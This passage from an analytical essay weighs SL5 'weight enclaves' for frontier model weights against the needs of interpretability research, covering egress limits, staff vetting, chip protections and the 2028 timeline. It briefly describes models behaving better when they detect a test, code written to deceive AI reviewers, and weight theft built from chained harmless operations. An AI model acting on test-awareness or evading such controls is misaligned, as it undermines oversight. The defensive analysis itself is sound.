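| Graded vetting that continues after hiring | Training, an exam and a contract |
| No outside network at all | No internet access by default, though users usually log in from outside |
| Shielded rooms and racks | A locked room at the Turing Institute's Tier 4, without the shielding |
| Accelerators that don't trust their host | None in normal use |
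| Physical inspection of chips | None in normal use |

The comparison with health enclaves is useful for the first three rows. A developer could borrow OpenSAFELY's way of organising work, including dummy data for debugging and a permanent record of every job. The last three rows would require builders, chip designers and hardware laboratories, and health data services have little relevant experience.

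A weight enclave would probably need to check outputs as well as limit egress. A gigabyte a day is very little of a frontier model, but it is more than enough to leak a research idea, and the standard is meant to protect ideas too. The standard recommends looking for hidden data and unusual traffic, but treats the physical egress limit as the one control that must not fail.

### Ten small changes in a day

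An interpretability researcher thinks a handful of internal features make a model behave better when it detects a test. The researcher plans to weaken one feature, observe the effect and use the result to choose the next change, and could make ten changes on a good day.

With interactive access, each change might take 5 minutes to write, 10 minutes to run and 15 minutes to think about, so a researcher who needs ten changes would finish in five hours.

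In a weight enclave, each change is new code that someone has to test and sign. If that adds four hours, the ten changes take 45 hours, or nearly six working days. If it adds a full day, they take more than two weeks, and the researcher has to remember the reasons for earlier changes throughout. A developer would lose much less on a month-long training run, because a day's review at the start adds little to the total time. The rule therefore causes the most delay for people who learn by making many small changes.

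The researcher can get some of the time back by submitting several experiments for review together. If the researcher knows all ten changes in advance, one review can cover them. If each change depends on the last result, the researcher can include the likely follow-ups. With two possible next steps each time, covering three steps takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments. Ten steps would then need four rounds of review instead of ten, though the reviewers would have 22 experiments to read. Covering all ten steps at once would take 1,023 experiments, which is too many to expect reviewers to read.

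A better answer might be a signed program that accepts settings. Reviewers would approve one tool for weakening features, and the researcher would choose the feature and how much to weaken it. The standard allows such requests to cross an enclave's boundary, so the work could again take about five hours. But the tool would only run experiments that somebody had thought of beforehand, and interpretability researchers often need to run new ones. If the developer made the tool flexible enough for almost any experiment, it would be close to a programming language, and a thief could use it to write their own programs.

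AI reviewers could also cut the wait from hours to minutes. This is an obvious option as of late 2026, but the standard warns that attackers may write code specifically to deceive AI reviewers. A developer could let AI review small changes to approved programs and have people review anything new.

The egress limit creates a different problem. Suppose a model produces 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every token it reads, and each number takes up two bytes. That is 2 megabytes per token. If a researcher runs 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each and saves everything, the data takes up 2 terabytes, as much as the whole model in the earlier example. Sending it out at 100 kilobits per second would take five years. The standard assumes that models are much larger than the results people need to take out, which can be false for raw interpretability data. The researcher would have to analyse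 the data inside the enclave and send out a graph, which works if the code for the graph is right the first time.

### Easier access for less sensitive models

The wider SL5 network is much more permissive than the enclaves. Researchers can run code there without full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The main purpose is to let AI models write and run their own experiments quickly. Covered models would stay in the enclaves and send out plans, which less capable models outside could carry out.

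Interpretability researchers could use the same arrangement. They might make their ten changes in a day on a weaker model in the wider network, then submit the two most interesting ones as signed jobs on the covered model. Findings about a weak model don't always hold for a strong one, but reviewers would have two experiments to read instead of ten.

The standard draws one line, between covered models and the rest. A developer could add more steps:

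- For an old model whose theft would do little harm, a good ordinary enclave with interactive access may be enough.
- For a model somewhat behind the frontier, researchers could work interactively inside the isolated network.
- For a covered model, they would use signed code or an approved tool with settings.

Nevo suggests something similar, with limited, vetted interfaces for most work and an isolated network for the most flexible access. RAND also thought better interfaces could ease the conflict over how many people should have access, because a person who can only send settings to a program is much less dangerous than one who can read the file. Models could move down a step as they age, except those that could still help someone make a biological weapon.

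But even the wider network is hard to get to. Every computer on it must be in a Red Zone, and under the March text only people in the top vetting grade may enter one without an escort. At least two authorised people must always be present. An ordinary researcher would need a custodian nearby all day, even to study a fairly harmless model. An academic would have to travel to the developer's site, unless a university built and staffed a windowless shielded room. The Task Force may relax these rules, but if it doesn't, a developer should probably keep its less sensitive models on a separate system for outsiders.

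### Can a company vet people like a government?

The Task Force is not sure that a private employer can vet applicants well enough. An employer can check public records, call referees and ask about debts, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's former professor works for a foreign intelligence service. The March standard describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private version of government clearance but leaves open whether that is strong enough.

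The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to come from a working copy of the revised standard, describes two possible ways to vet staff. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides whom to clear. This would give the strongest assurance but might need new laws. The second is the private five-grade scheme, which developers could use without the government, though government information would improve it greatly. The text calls vetting at the highest grades an active area of research, so a developer can't yet simply buy it.

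In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that government clearance was too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff were not American citizens. Thiergart also thought that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The standard does not settle how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent level, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring it calls for. These questions would be at least as hard for an enclave that admitted academics from several countries.

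The company's own security chief would also certify its Red Zones. The Task Force rightly lists this among its doubts, since a government inspector would have less to lose than the security chief by failing a building that cost several billion dollars.

### What current chips and cables can't do

Chipmakers already sell some of the protection that a weight enclave needs. NVIDIA describes a system that encrypts memory so that the host can't read a model's weights while they are in use. The system releases the decryption key only after checking that the expected software is running. This better protects a company that rents computers from an owner it doesn't entirely trust.

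Commercial designs fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a secure area in the host's main processor, whereas SL5 calls for the accelerator to protect itself. These designs also don't claim to withstand physical attacks, so they don't cover an attack by a repair engineer working for a state. NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat, which should help protect data that travels between chips but doesn't by itself stop physical attacks.

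The remaining gap is that individually harmless operations can add up to a theft. One approved operation might copy a few numbers, another might change their format and a third might write them to a log. A compromised host could repeat the three until it had sent out as much of the model as the egress limit allowed. The Task Force sees two promising remedies. The accelerator could reject any unapproved sequence of operations, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Or the developer could merge many small operations into one large block and check it as a whole.

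Both would suit a company that runs the same calculation millions of times, but they work badly for interpretability because the researcher wants to stop partway through the calculation and change something. The Task Force also lists this as an open question.

It is also unclear whether any long-distance link can withstand a top intelligence service, even with several encryption devices in a row. Governments have access to stronger devices than private companies can normally buy. A research enclave could avoid part of this problem by keeping the weights and the researchers on one site, but a university connecting from elsewhere would still depend on a long-distance link.

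### Is 2028 realistic?

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It wants the buildings, chips and vetted people ready in case a model turns out to need them, but it doesn't expect developers to work at SL5 from now on.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that developers could build an SL5 site today with proven technology, provided that it only ran finished models. Data would pass through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The software would be fixed and few people would ever enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response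 and trials.

This is encouraging for a government that wants to query a model, but much less so for the researcher with ten changes to make, because fixed software rules out most interpretability work.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), from a related RAND project, treats restrictions as central to security. Comer and Young listed everything a data centre does and then removed whatever it could manage without. They ended up with a special-purpose site that had fixed software, no networking and almost nobody on the premises. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". If they are right, weight enclaves have a serious problem, because they are supposed to support training, fine-tuning and interpretability as well as inference. The problem would be worse for a strengthened health enclave, which is a general-purpose system with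 controls added. The best solution is probably to build separate enclaves for separate jobs, so that the one for interpretability holds one model and a small set of tools.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as it stood in May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic has a reason to find the idea impractical, since it would have to pay for such a network and put up with it, but it also knows better than most outsiders how its staff work. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Standard, though the Task Force notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

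Anthropic had started two ambitious security research projects by April. Results from its high-security prototypes would be much better evidence of how much such security hinders research than any invented example. The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

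The US government is now also involved, at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks for a July workshop on the SL5 Standard, a separate RAND standard for SL3, and a version of the secure-room rules adapted to AI data centres. The same month it published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines gaps in current protection and makes basic recommendations. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thought they were unlikely without government support.

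A small site that only runs finished models could plausibly be ready by 2028, but a weight enclave where people do research looks less likely by then. Chipmakers have to design the missing protections into an accelerator and then manufacture it, which takes years, and the vetting scheme may depend on laws that have not been passed. If Anthropic is right that AI could automate top research teams' work as soon as early 2027, even an enclave that opened by 2028 might come after the first model that needed it.
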